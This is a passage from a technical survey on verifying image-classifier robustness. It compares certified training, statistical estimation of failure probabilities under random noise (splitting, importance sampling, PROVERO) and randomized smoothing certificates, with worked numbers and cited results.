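The students' robust accuracy is known fairly precisely, because its upper and lower limits are at most 3.3 percentage points apart. For the teachers, Melis and colleagues give a proved accuracy of about 0%, because the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds. Ten images are too few for that conclusion, since a verifier that could prove a quarter of all images robust would still fail on all ten in about 6% of random samples. Still, the teachers are clearly much harder to verify than the students.

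Accuracy on unaltered images falls by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it falls by 9.5 points at a radius of 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255. AutoAttack's upper limit on accuracy under attack also falls on CIFAR-10, by 4.0 and 5.3 points at those radii, so the student may be less robust than its teacher even though more of its robustness is proved. Someone who needs a guarantee may accept these losses, but the teacher is probably the better choice if the only goal is to get as many correct answers as possible under attack.

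The developer can adjust the balance by changing the weight of the interval loss. On TinyImageNet, reducing this weight steadily improved accuracy on unaltered images. The share of images proved robust also rose at first, then fell sharply once the weight became too small.

Among the ReLU networks compared, the students have the highest proved accuracy at every setting, but their lead is small. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student leads the next best method by 0.32 points, while a second run of the same method with the same settings scored 0.24 points lower. SortNet, which has a different architecture, reached 40.39% at that setting, compared with the student's 35.84%, and was slightly more accurate on unaltered images.

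Lipschitz regularisation has a similar effect for L2 perturbations. It restricts how much each layer can amplify a change, so multiplying the layers' largest amplification factors gives a usable upper bound on how far the scores can move. In Chiu and colleagues' tests, this calculation alone proved 77% of images robust on the regularised MNIST ConvLarge network, in one second per image, but proved none on the five networks without regularisation. The regularised MNIST networks classified only 79% to 89.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.5% for the others.

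This kind of training helps only if the evaluator can influence how the developer builds the network. It also doesn't make every later question easy. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* examined which pixels a prediction depends on, using networks with about 230,000 ReLUs from the certified-training literature. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard approach found no counterexamples in several hours of computation per image.

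## Estimating how often random perturbations fail

Many images stay undecided because a proof is too hard to find. An easier problem is to estimate the violation probability v, the probability that the classifier is wrong when the perturbation is random. Sampling needs only forward passes, so it works on any network that can classify an image. A few thousand draws are enough if v is around 1%. Direct sampling is infeasible if v is 10^−12, and most research on sampling tries to estimate such small probabilities with fewer passes.

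### Plain Monte Carlo

The evaluator first has to choose a noise distribution, usually uniform noise within an L-infinity or L2 radius, or independent Gaussian noise on every pixel value. In high dimensions, almost every uniform draw from an L2 ball has nearly the full permitted length. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one in 10^13 draws are shorter than 99% of the radius.

The strength of the noise matters even more. For the linear frog classifier from the second section, the L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary is 0.87. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the violation probability is

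v = Φ(−0.87/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 2 × 10^−18 for σ = 0.1, 7 × 10^−6 for σ = 0.2 and 0.2% for σ = 0.3. Doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 makes failures about four trillion times as likely. A very small violation probability therefore means little unless the evaluator knows the strength of the real noise accurately.

After choosing the distribution, the evaluator draws n perturbations, counts the failures k and estimates the failure probability v as k/n. The standard error is √(v(1 − v)/n), so for small v the relative error is about 1/√(nv). The first failure occurs after 1/v draws on average, and a relative error of 10% requires about 100/v draws, which is 10,000 for v = 1% and 10^14 for v = 10^−12. At 1,000 forward passes per second, 10^14 draws would take about 3,000 years.

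The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when there are few failures. With two failures in 10,000 draws, it runs from −0.008% to 0.048%. The exact binomial interval runs from 0.002% to 0.072%, so the usual one is too low at both ends. With no failures, the usual interval has zero width, so the evaluator should use the 3/n rule instead.

Estimates of a rare event's probability also tend to be too low, even when they are correct on average. Suppose v is one in a million and the evaluator makes 100,000 draws. About 90% of such experiments produce no failures, so the estimate is zero. Most of the others produce one failure, so the estimate is ten times too high.

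### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. Suppose that one in ten random perturbations brings the frog's margin below 1.0, and that one in ten of those brings it below 0.8. Then one in a hundred brings it below 0.8, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each of these one-in-ten fractions. For neural networks, Webb and colleagues used an adaptive version, which chooses the levels as it runs.

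1. Draw N random perturbations and compute their margins.
2. Sort them, and set the level at the margin that the lowest tenth reach. If that margin is below zero, set the level to zero.
3. Record the share of perturbations at or below the level. This is one tenth, except possibly in the last round.
4. Discard the others, and copy the survivors at random until there are N perturbations again.
5. Try to move each copy M times by a small random amount. A copy stays where it is if the move would take its margin above the level or, for uniform noise, take it out of the perturbation set.
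6. Return to step 2, unless the level has reached zero.
7. Multiply all the recorded shares to get the estimate of v.

The moves in step 5 form a Markov chain, a random process in which each position depends only on the one before. Ideally, the moves spread the copies out until the copies resemble fresh random draws from all the perturbations at or below the level.

If v is 10^−12, splitting needs 12 levels, because 0.1^12 = 10^−12. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the first round takes 10,000 forward passes and each of the 11 rounds of moves between levels takes 10 million, for a total of about 110 million. If the moves worked perfectly, each recorded share would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009. The twelve variances add up to 0.0108, which gives a relative error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 900,000 times as many passes for the same accuracy. For v =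 10^−24, splitting takes only about twice as many passes as for 10^−12, and the relative error rises to 15%.

If no counterexample exists, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the run when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. This result doesn't prove that the image is robust, because v may be positive but smaller than the minimum, or the moves may have missed the failures.

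### Comparisons with proofs and plain sampling

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network small enough for formal verification. It has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties with known answers, 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for each of these and returned an estimate of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

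Webb and colleagues next tested fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For ten images from each dataset, they compared splitting with plain sampling with 5 billion draws, at radii where failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them. The estimates agreed closely, but splitting took a few minutes per estimate and plain sampling about twenty.

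On MNIST, 250 moves per copy gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many inputs and needed more moves for comparable accuracy; Webb and colleagues tried up to 2,000. Few other comparisons change the input size while keeping the hidden layers the same, although the training data also differ here. The result suggests that splitting needs more passes as images get larger, while the number of draws in plain sampling depends only on v and the desired accuracy.

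Another test used a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters. Only 300 perturbations fitted in memory at once, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. The results agreed with those from 5 million plain draws, which took about an hour, but plain sampling can check the estimates only for the more common failures. With N = 300, even perfect moves would give a relative error of about 60% at v = 10^−12.

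In another experiment, the researchers tracked an MNIST network during training meant to make it provably robust at a radius of 0.1. They estimated v for 50 images, down to a minimum of about 10^−109. Robustness at a radius of 0.2 improved throughout training, but robustness at 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data. The verifier used for comparison ran out of memory at both radii. Splitting could therefore measure changes that this verifier couldn't, though splitting could not prove any image robust.

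### A test that keeps two samples

Often the evaluator only needs to know whether v is below some threshold. For this purpose, Tit, Furon and Rousset reduced splitting to as few as two samples in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021). At each step, their test discards the sample with the higher margin and replaces it with a random one that has a lower margin than the discarded sample. The test stops when both samples are failures or after a fixed number of steps.

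With N samples, the number of replacements before the test reaches the failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/v). For two samples and v = 10^−30, the mean is 138. If v is 10^−30 or more, the test has at most a 1% chance of making 167 replacements without reaching a failure, so an evaluator who sees this happen can declare v to be below 10^−30 with at most a 1% risk of error.

To replace a sample, the test copies the remaining one and tries to move the copy t times. With t = 40, the whole test takes about 6,700 passes. Plain sampling would need about 4.6 × 10^30 draws without a failure to support the same claim. However, the test estimates v itself poorly. With two samples, an estimate near 10^−30 would typically be too high or too low by a factor of about 350.

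This guarantee doesn't require many samples, unlike the test by Huang and colleagues, which uses the central limit theorem. But it assumes that every replacement is a perfect random draw from the perturbations with lower margins. Tit and colleagues prove that the moves approach this ideal exponentially fast as t grows, but t is only 20 or 40 in their experiments.

Tit and colleagues compared the test with ERAN, a verifier, on 225 problems for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, using a threshold of 10^−50. The test passed all 107 cases that ERAN proved safe, but also 9 that ERAN did not certify. They attribute these errors to the threshold still being too high, which is hard to believe for networks with only five inputs. A cube-shaped failure region with a probability of 10^−50 would be about 10^−10 of the input range wide in each direction, which is finer than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can usually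 resolve. If ERAN was right about these cases, the moves probably never reached the failures. The decisions were the same in all ten runs, so repeating the test did not reveal the problem.

On MNIST, the test used a threshold of 10^−35 and took about one second per image. At an L-infinity radius of 0.015, 99% of images passed the test, and ERAN's faster, incomplete method proved 82% robust. At a radius of 0.1, the figures were 85% and 22%. Some images that passed the test but that ERAN did not prove robust may still be robust, and others may have counterexamples that random noise almost never hits.

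The ImageNet experiments used 100 correctly classified images per network and a threshold of 10^−15. At a radius of 0.02, ResNet50 passed on 81% of images, with an average of 1,537 forward passes and 34 seconds per image. MobileNet passed on 71%, with 1,388 passes and 21 seconds. At a radius of 0.06, both networks failed more often and the test stopped earlier, after an average of 1,160 passes for ResNet50 and 1,037 for MobileNet. These pass counts are very small for images with 150,528 input values, but they don't establish whether 20 moves per replacement are enough at that size.

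### When the moves do not reach the failures

High-dimensional sets are difficult to explore with random moves. Suppose each move changes every pixel value by a random amount of up to 1% of epsilon, and a sampling method rejects any move that leaves the L-infinity perturbation set. From a typical point, the chance that a move stays inside the set is about 14% for MNIST, 0.05% for CIFAR-10 and 10^−163 for ImageNet. Much smaller steps would be rejected less often, but the samples would hardly move.

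Tit and colleagues avoid this problem by generating each pixel's change from a Gaussian variable g, as epsilon × (2Φ(g) − 1). To move a sample, they replace every g with

(g + sh)/√(1 + s²),

where h is fresh Gaussian noise and s sets the size of the step. The new variable has exactly the same distribution as the old one, so a move never leaves the perturbation set. The method rejects it only if the margin becomes too high.

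Even so, most random directions in a large image barely change the margin. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, therefore used the gradient to guide the moves. They replaced the strict levels with a weight of exp(−β × margin) for correctly classified perturbations and 1 for failures. As β grows, the first weight shrinks towards zero. At each stage, a sample gets a random velocity and follows a path that the gradient bends towards lower margins. The method then accepts or rejects the end point so as to keep the distribution correct. This is called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and a simpler version with one gradient step per move is called Langevin Monte Carlo.

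On linear problems with known answers, the gradient methods were more accurate than random moves for the same number of passes, counting each gradient as two passes. With many passes, this advantage disappeared for v = 10^−6 but remained clear for v = 10^−12.

On an MNIST network at a radius of 0.15, Webb and colleagues' method needed about 500 moves per level to reach the reference value. With fewer moves, its estimates were much too low. The Hamiltonian method needed 10 moves per stage, and its estimates varied much less over 100 runs. One Hamiltonian move can take several gradient evaluations, so the method saves less than a factor of 50 in computation. The reference value came from a very long run of the same Hamiltonian method, so this comparison would not reveal an error that all the methods share.

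The ImageNet tests used one image for ResNet18 and one for MobileNetV2. On ResNet18, at a radius of 0.01, Webb and colleagues' method returned zero even with many samples and moves, while the gradient methods found failures. An evaluator relying on Webb and colleagues' method would have wrongly reported that failures were too rare to measure. On MobileNetV2, at a radius of 0.13, the estimates from a version with random Gaussian moves were also clearly too low. The 2021 test uses random Gaussian moves too, with only 20 per replacement on ImageNet, so some of the images it passed may have violation probabilities well above 10^−15.

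Even with better moves, any splitting method can miss a failure region. Suppose one region has a probability of 10^−12 and the margin falls steadily towards it, while another has a probability of 10^−9 but the margin around it stays high except very close to it. The early levels keep the samples heading for the first region and discard those near the second. Most runs would then agree on an estimate near 10^−12, which is a thousand times too low.

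### Sampling around a known counterexample

Importance sampling draws perturbations from a different distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. An attack can guide the choice of distribution by showing where failures occur. Each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original density and q is the new one, and every other draw counts as zero. If q covers all the failures, the expected value per draw is exactly v, the probability of failure under p.

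If a linear classifier fails under Gaussian noise with probability v = 10^−12, the boundary is about 7 standard deviations from the image. When the evaluator centres the noise on the nearest boundary point, half of the draws fail, and about 800 draws estimate v with a relative error of 10%, whatever the input dimension. Plain sampling needs 10^14 draws for the same error.

Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, used attacks to guide the sampling. They report accurate estimates for various MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Thales Group's software package *Statistical Reliability ML* also uses attacks to find the most probable failure point.

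Tit and Furon acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the attack and cannot handle ImageNet. If the attack misses the most important failure region, the estimate may be much too low. Arief, Cen and colleagues, who developed an importance-sampling method for autonomous vehicles, warn that rare failures can lead to serious underestimates that are hard to detect.

Curvature may explain why ImageNet is so much harder than CIFAR-10. Suppose that the nearest boundary point is again 7 standard deviations away, but the boundary curves away from the image like a sphere with a radius of 10,000 standard deviations, which is nearly flat in any one direction. Random noise in all the other directions adds only about 0.15 standard deviations to the distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10, but about 7.5 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, almost none of the draws centred on the nearest boundary point would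 then fail, and the true violation probability would be below 10^−47, instead of 10^−12 for a flat boundary.

An evaluator can also skip sampling and calculate an estimate directly. If the network is roughly linear near the image and there is one serious rival class, the violation probability under Gaussian noise is

v ≈ Φ(−m/(σ‖g‖)),

where m is the margin and ‖g‖ is the L2 length of its gradient. This takes one forward and one backward pass. With many rival classes, the calculation has to allow for the fact that one perturbation can lower several margins at once. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, introduced the first analytical estimators for this multi-class problem. They report that the estimators are accurate and efficient on standard deep networks, and use them to find especially vulnerable images.

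A linear estimate is more reliable for common failures than for rare ones. If the distance to the boundary is wrong by 10%, an estimate of 2.3% (a boundary 2 standard deviations away) should be 1.4% or 3.6%, while an estimate of 10^−12 could be wrong by a factor of more than 100 in either direction.

### Testing a less extreme threshold

Many applications don't need a claim about failure rates as low as 10^−12. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool that tests failure rates against thresholds such as 0.1%. It uses only independent random draws rather than Markov chains, so poor mixing cannot affect the result.

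The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error risk δ. PROVERO should return "yes" if v is at most θ and "no" if v is above θ + η, with at most a δ risk of error in each case. If v is between these values, either answer is acceptable. Under the bounds that Baluta and colleagues use, estimating v to the required precision takes about 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws, or 55 million when θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%.

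PROVERO saves draws by running easier tests first. If v is 30%, it can test whether v is far above the threshold instead of distinguishing 10% from 10.1%. It then needs only 4,246 draws to conclude that v is too high. If the easy tests are inconclusive, PROVERO narrows the range step by step. It divides the permitted error risk among all the tests, so the overall guarantee still holds.

Baluta and colleagues tested 33 MNIST networks and 5 ImageNet networks. PROVERO returned a definite answer in more than 95% of the MNIST cases and more than 98% of the ImageNet cases. ERAN timed out on all the ImageNet networks, and on MNIST it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs at radii above 0.05. Whenever ERAN proved an MNIST image robust, PROVERO also returned "yes".

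The table compares how much computation each sampling method used per image. For splitting, it gives the passes per level at the largest number of moves.

| Method | Dataset | Result | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | estimate of v | 5 billion | 20 minutes |
| Plain sampling | CIFAR-100 | estimate of v | 5 million | 1 hour |
| Multilevel splitting | MNIST | estimate of v | 10 million per level | a few minutes |
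| Multilevel splitting | CIFAR-10 | estimate of v | 20 million per level | a few minutes |
| Multilevel splitting | CIFAR-100 | estimate of v | 600,000 per level | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Two-sample test | ImageNet | v below 10^−15 or not | 1,037 to 1,537 | 15 to 34 seconds |
| PROVERO | MNIST | v below 0.01% or above 0.11% | 80,424 | 30 seconds |
| PROVERO | ImageNet | v below 0.1% or above 0.2% | 640,000 to 750,000 | about half an hour |

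The two-sample test appears to need far fewer passes than PROVERO to support a much stronger claim, but that claim depends on how well the moves work, whereas PROVERO requires only independent draws.

PROVERO also uses more draws than necessary. About 2,300 draws without a failure are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that v is below 0.2%. An ordinary binomial test can distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% after 30,000 to 35,000 draws, with about a 1% chance of error in either direction. An evaluator with a fixed threshold can therefore get the same kind of guarantee as PROVERO on ImageNet with about a twentieth of the passes.

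Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for the size of the margin. If an evaluator draws 9,999 perturbations and the lowest margin is 0.3, a new draw from the same distribution has at most a one in 10,000 chance of a margin below 0.3, because each of the 10,000 draws is equally likely to be the lowest. This holds exactly for any network and any image size.

The one in 10,000 is an average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn. For 95% confidence about the sample actually drawn, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%, the same as under the 3/n rule. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to rule out rare failures. However, it can put bounds on a network's output values as well as count failures, which is useful when even a small positive margin would be a concern.

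### Certain bounds on the probability

Branch and bound can also compute lower and upper bounds on the violation probability v, with no statistical error. The verifier splits the perturbation set into boxes and bounds the margin in each one. A box is safe if the margin is positive throughout it, and fails entirely if the margin is never positive. The total probability of the failing boxes is a lower bound on v, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

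For example, let x₁ and x₂ be uniform between −1 and 1, and take the two-neuron network from the previous section with the constant lowered from 2.2 to 1:

margin = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 1.

- When x₂ is positive, the margin is always positive. This half of the square is safe.
- When x₁ is below −0.5 and x₂ is negative, the second neuron is off and the margin is at least 1. Another 12.5% of the square is safe.
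- When x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is below −0.5, both neurons are on and the margin is 2x₂ + 1, which is negative. This 6.25% of the square fails.

The violation probability is therefore between 6.25% and 37.5%. The exact value is 10.9%, and further splits would bring both bounds closer to it.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) combined this idea with modern bound propagation in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. They prove that their algorithm is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. It reduced solving times from tens of minutes to tens of seconds on several benchmarks from the literature. It can also check fairness, for example by comparing how often a network gives each of two groups a favourable result.

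Large images remain a problem because the method splits the inputs. As the previous section showed, halving the range of one CIFAR-10 pixel value barely improves the bounds. Splitting on neurons would help more, but it creates irregular regions whose probabilities are hard to calculate. To show that v is below 10^−12, the verifier must also prove that all but one trillionth of the perturbation set is safe, which is nearly as hard as proving the image robust.

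### Everyday risk and deliberate attacks

Supporters of violation probability argue that perfect robustness is often the wrong standard. Webb and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose network will almost certainly have some counterexamples, but whose manufacturer still needs to know whether it is safe enough to use. Huang and colleagues add that the region without counterexamples is usually too small to cover real disturbances, such as a raindrop on the lens. They cite a result that more than 90% of regions of radius 2/255 were unsafe for a well-trained ImageNet network.

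Evaluators can also adapt the definition of failure to the application. Huang and colleagues point out that mistaking a car for a truck may do no harm if the autonomous vehicle avoids it anyway, so an evaluator could count only the cases in which the network detects no vehicle.

The main objection to measuring the failure rate is that an attacker needs only one counterexample. The first of Baluta and colleagues' two replies is that some defences depend on the share of perturbations that fail rather than on the nearest failure. This is especially true of smoothed classifiers, which take a vote over many noisy copies of the image. That is a good reason to measure the base network's failure rate, but the rate still doesn't measure the base network's own security.

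Their second reply is that the best known attack keeps changing, while sampling gives a stable measure that also predicts the results of attacks. For each image, they found the largest radius at which PROVERO still put the violation probability below about 0.1%. Across 38 networks, the correlation between this radius and the smallest perturbation found by an attack averaged 0.86 for PGD, with a range of 0.58 to 0.98, and 0.84 for Carlini–Wagner.

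Baluta and colleagues suggest using the sampled radius to compare the robustness of two networks. But they calculated each correlation across 25 images on one network, where images that tolerated more noise also tended to be harder to attack. This doesn't show that a network which tolerates more noise than another is also harder to attack. The MNIST networks of Ford and colleagues in the second section are a counterexample, because the one better protected against small worst-case changes did worse under noise.

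Webb and colleagues say that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary. The counterexamples may have zero probability, or a probability below the minimum that the method can detect. Lowering that minimum to 10^−35 or 10^−50 does not solve this, because an attack on the linear frog classifier succeeds even though the violation probability is below 10^−167.

Such small probabilities are rarely useful for assessing everyday risk either. If a camera takes 30 pictures per second and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, a failure occurs about every nine hours, which is worth knowing. At 10^−15, a failure would occur about once in a million years, and errors on unaltered images would matter far more.

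Independent pixel noise is also a poor model of most real disturbances. Rain, blur and changes in light affect many pixels together, so their failure rate may differ greatly from the rate under uniform noise. Sampling can estimate it if the evaluator has a realistic simulator or enough recorded examples. A failure rate measured under simulated rain is better evidence of a car's safety than a failure probability of 10^−30 under unrealistic noise.

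Plain sampling is usually enough to estimate the average failure rate over a test set. Tit and colleagues (2023) note that this average is much larger than the rate for a typical image, because a few fragile images cause most of the failures. If 1% of images fail on a tenth of random perturbations, the average is at least 0.1%, however robust the other images are. An evaluator who picks a new image and a new perturbation for every draw can estimate that average to within 10% with about 100,000 forward passes. Splitting and importance sampling are needed only for claims about rare failures on particular images.

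## Certifying a noise-averaged classifier

Randomized smoothing turns a network into a smoothed classifier, which labels an image by taking a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of it. Random sampling can then give a worst-case guarantee against deliberate attacks, with a small, stated chance of error, which it cannot do for an ordinary network. The guarantee doesn't cover the original network, so it is useful only if the owner deploys the smoothed classifier.

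### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c).

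Let p be the probability of that class. If p is above one half, g returns the same class for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.25 and f recognises the frog in 99% of noisy copies, the certified radius is 0.58.

To see why, suppose that an attacker moves the frog image by an L2 distance r. The noisy copies now centre on a new point, but they still overlap heavily with the old ones. We know only that f was wrong on 1% of the old copies. In the worst case, these errors all lie in the direction in which the attacker moved the image, so that the new copies hit them as often as possible. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's move. For this f, the probability of "frog" falls to

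Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other base classifier with the same p can do worse. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, this kind of bound holds for any architecture and any image. It also limits how far the vote can fall before the edge of the radius. At a distance of 0.25, f still recognises the frog in at least 91% of copies.

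Ford and colleagues use the same formula to estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error, but their estimate requires a nearly flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, the formula guarantees a minimum distance whatever the boundary's shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case. The guarantee holds even if the base network has a counterexample right beside the image, since a few errors among the noisy copies don't change the majority.

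Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For a linear base classifier, such as the one in the second section, the certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary.

### Certifying one image

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify n fresh copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many belong to that class.
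3. Calculate a lower confidence limit on p from the exact binomial distribution. The risk that the true p is below this limit is at most α, usually 0.1%.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because reusing the first sample would give too high an estimate for a class that happened to do well in it.

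Suppose the classifier correctly labels 99% of the noisy copies of the frog and σ is 0.25. The certified radius is 0.49 with 1,000 draws, 0.55 with 10,000 and 0.57 with 100,000. Unlimited draws would raise it only to 0.58.

The 0.1% risk applies to each image, so we should expect at most ten invalid certificates among 10,000 certified images, ignoring rounding errors. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even this risk is too high for security-critical uses and that reducing it takes significantly more samples. However, when all the copies agree, reducing the risk to one in a million takes only twice as many draws for the same radius, though no number of draws reduces it to zero.

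### How many draws a radius takes

If all n copies agree, the lower limit on p is α^(1/n). With 100,000 draws and a risk α of 0.1%, the limit is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. The smoothed classifier may be robust much farther out, but 100,000 draws cannot certify a larger radius at this risk. The table gives the fewest draws that can certify each radius at the same risk, assuming all copies agree.

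| Certified radius | Fewest draws |
|---|---|
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
| 7.6σ | 5 × 10^14 |

Doubling the limit from 3.8σ to 7.6σ takes about five billion times as many draws. At a millisecond per forward pass, the draws for one image would take more than 15,000 years. Multilevel splitting could estimate such a small failure probability with far fewer passes, but Cohen and colleagues did not use it because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee.

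As in plain sampling, image size affects only the time per pass. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 draws to certify a CIFAR-10 image in 15 seconds and an ImageNet image in 110 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 500 ImageNet images take about 15 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take two months. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports 4 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 80 seconds for ImageNet with the same method on an A800, a data-centre card. ImageNet images have 49 times as many inputs as CIFAR-10 images but took only 7 to 20 times as long, though the networks also differed between the two datasets.

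### Why L-infinity guarantees shrink with dimension

The number of input values, d, matters for L-infinity guarantees. Changing every value by ε gives a perturbation of L2 length ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. An L2 radius of 1 covers L-infinity changes of 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.66/255 on ImageNet, which is less than one step of a stored pixel value. Covering 8/255 on ImageNet would take an L2 radius of 12.2, and with 100,000 draws that would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

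On CIFAR-10, smoothing can compete with proofs at small L-infinity radii but not at large ones. To cover an L-infinity radius of 2/255, smoothing must certify an L2 radius of 0.43. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) certified 65.5% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, about the same as the 65.1% that Melis and colleagues proved for their student network at 2/255. The smoothed classifier was also more accurate on unaltered images (91.2% against 79.2%), though it used extra training data. To cover 8/255, smoothing must certify an L2 radius of 1.74. The best result at 1.75 in a table in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) is 8.8%, while Melis and colleagues proved 35.8% at 8/255.

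Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate stronger noise. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels in a 224 × 224 image reduces independent noise to a quarter of its strength. If the larger image contained no additional detail, σ could therefore grow in proportion to √d, and the L-infinity radius would stay the same. Sun and colleagues' tests provide some evidence for this. With σ = 1.0, the same kind of smoothed classifier got 56.0% of unaltered ImageNet images and 48.0% of CIFAR-10 images right, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten. But keeping the same L-infinity radius on ImageNet would require a σ seven times as large as on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on ImageNet has already fallen steeply by σ = 1.0.

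In 2020, three groups studied whether another kind of noise could avoid the factor √d. The linear classifier from the second section shows why this is hard. An attacker can change its margin in proportion to εd, while independent noise mostly cancels and changes it only in proportion to σ√d. To hide the attacker's change, σ must be roughly as large as ε√d, whatever the noise distribution.

The three results make different assumptions:

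- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise on each input value is independent and comes from the same distribution. For a broad class of such distributions, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Noise spread uniformly over an L-infinity box does worse, with a limit that shrinks as 1/d.
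- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution but require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier. For 99% of the pixels, the standard deviation of the noise must then grow in proportion to ε√d. It must also be larger when the gap between the top two classes is small.
- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) assumes that the certificate uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. No smoothing method can then certify useful accuracy beyond an L-infinity radius of order 1/√d. The proof covers two-class problems, and the paper leaves open whether an equally strong limit applies to more classes.

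These theorems explain why changing the noise hasn't solved the problem. They don't rule out a certificate that uses information about the base network beyond its vote, and they don't limit the deterministic bounds in the section on proofs.

For Gaussian noise, a bound by Wu and colleagues (2021), which *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates, limits the certified L2 radius to about 5σ for any image size. The bound contains the factor 5/√d, which shrinks as the dimension d grows, but it multiplies this factor by a distance close to the noise's typical length, σ√d, so the dimension cancels out.

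### Using fewer draws

An evaluator who only needs to know whether the certified radius exceeds a preset value can often stop sampling early. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) proposes testing in stages, starting with a small batch of samples. The test ends if the confidence limits from that batch already certify the preset radius or show that further sampling is unlikely to succeed. Otherwise, the evaluator draws a much larger batch.

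Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every draw would raise the risk of error, because each check adds another chance to be wrong. Confidence sequences avoid this because their limits hold at all sample sizes at once. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), confidence sequences reduced the average number of draws on CIFAR-10 from 1,976 with the staged method to 531 at a radius of 0.5, and from 4,623 to 2,130 at a radius of 2. At a radius of 0.5, the average time fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds per image. These savings depend on asking a yes-or-no question. Narrowing the estimate of p to an interval of width 0.01 still took about 198,000 draws.

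*RRISE* (2026) describes two other ways to reduce the number of draws. One is to use fewer on easy images and more on ambiguous ones, and the other is to reuse results after a developer modifies the network. For example, suppose the old network recognised the frog in at least 98% of noisy copies and the new one disagrees with it on at most 1%. The new network must then recognise the frog in at least 97%. If 1,000 draws produce no disagreement, we can be 99.9% confident that the two networks disagree on less than 0.7% of copies. Those 1,000 draws are far quicker than another 100,000, but the risks of error in the two estimates must be added together.

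The evaluator can also get a larger radius from the same draws. The usual procedure assumes that all the wrong answers belong to one rival class. If the runner-up has probability q, the full formula is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

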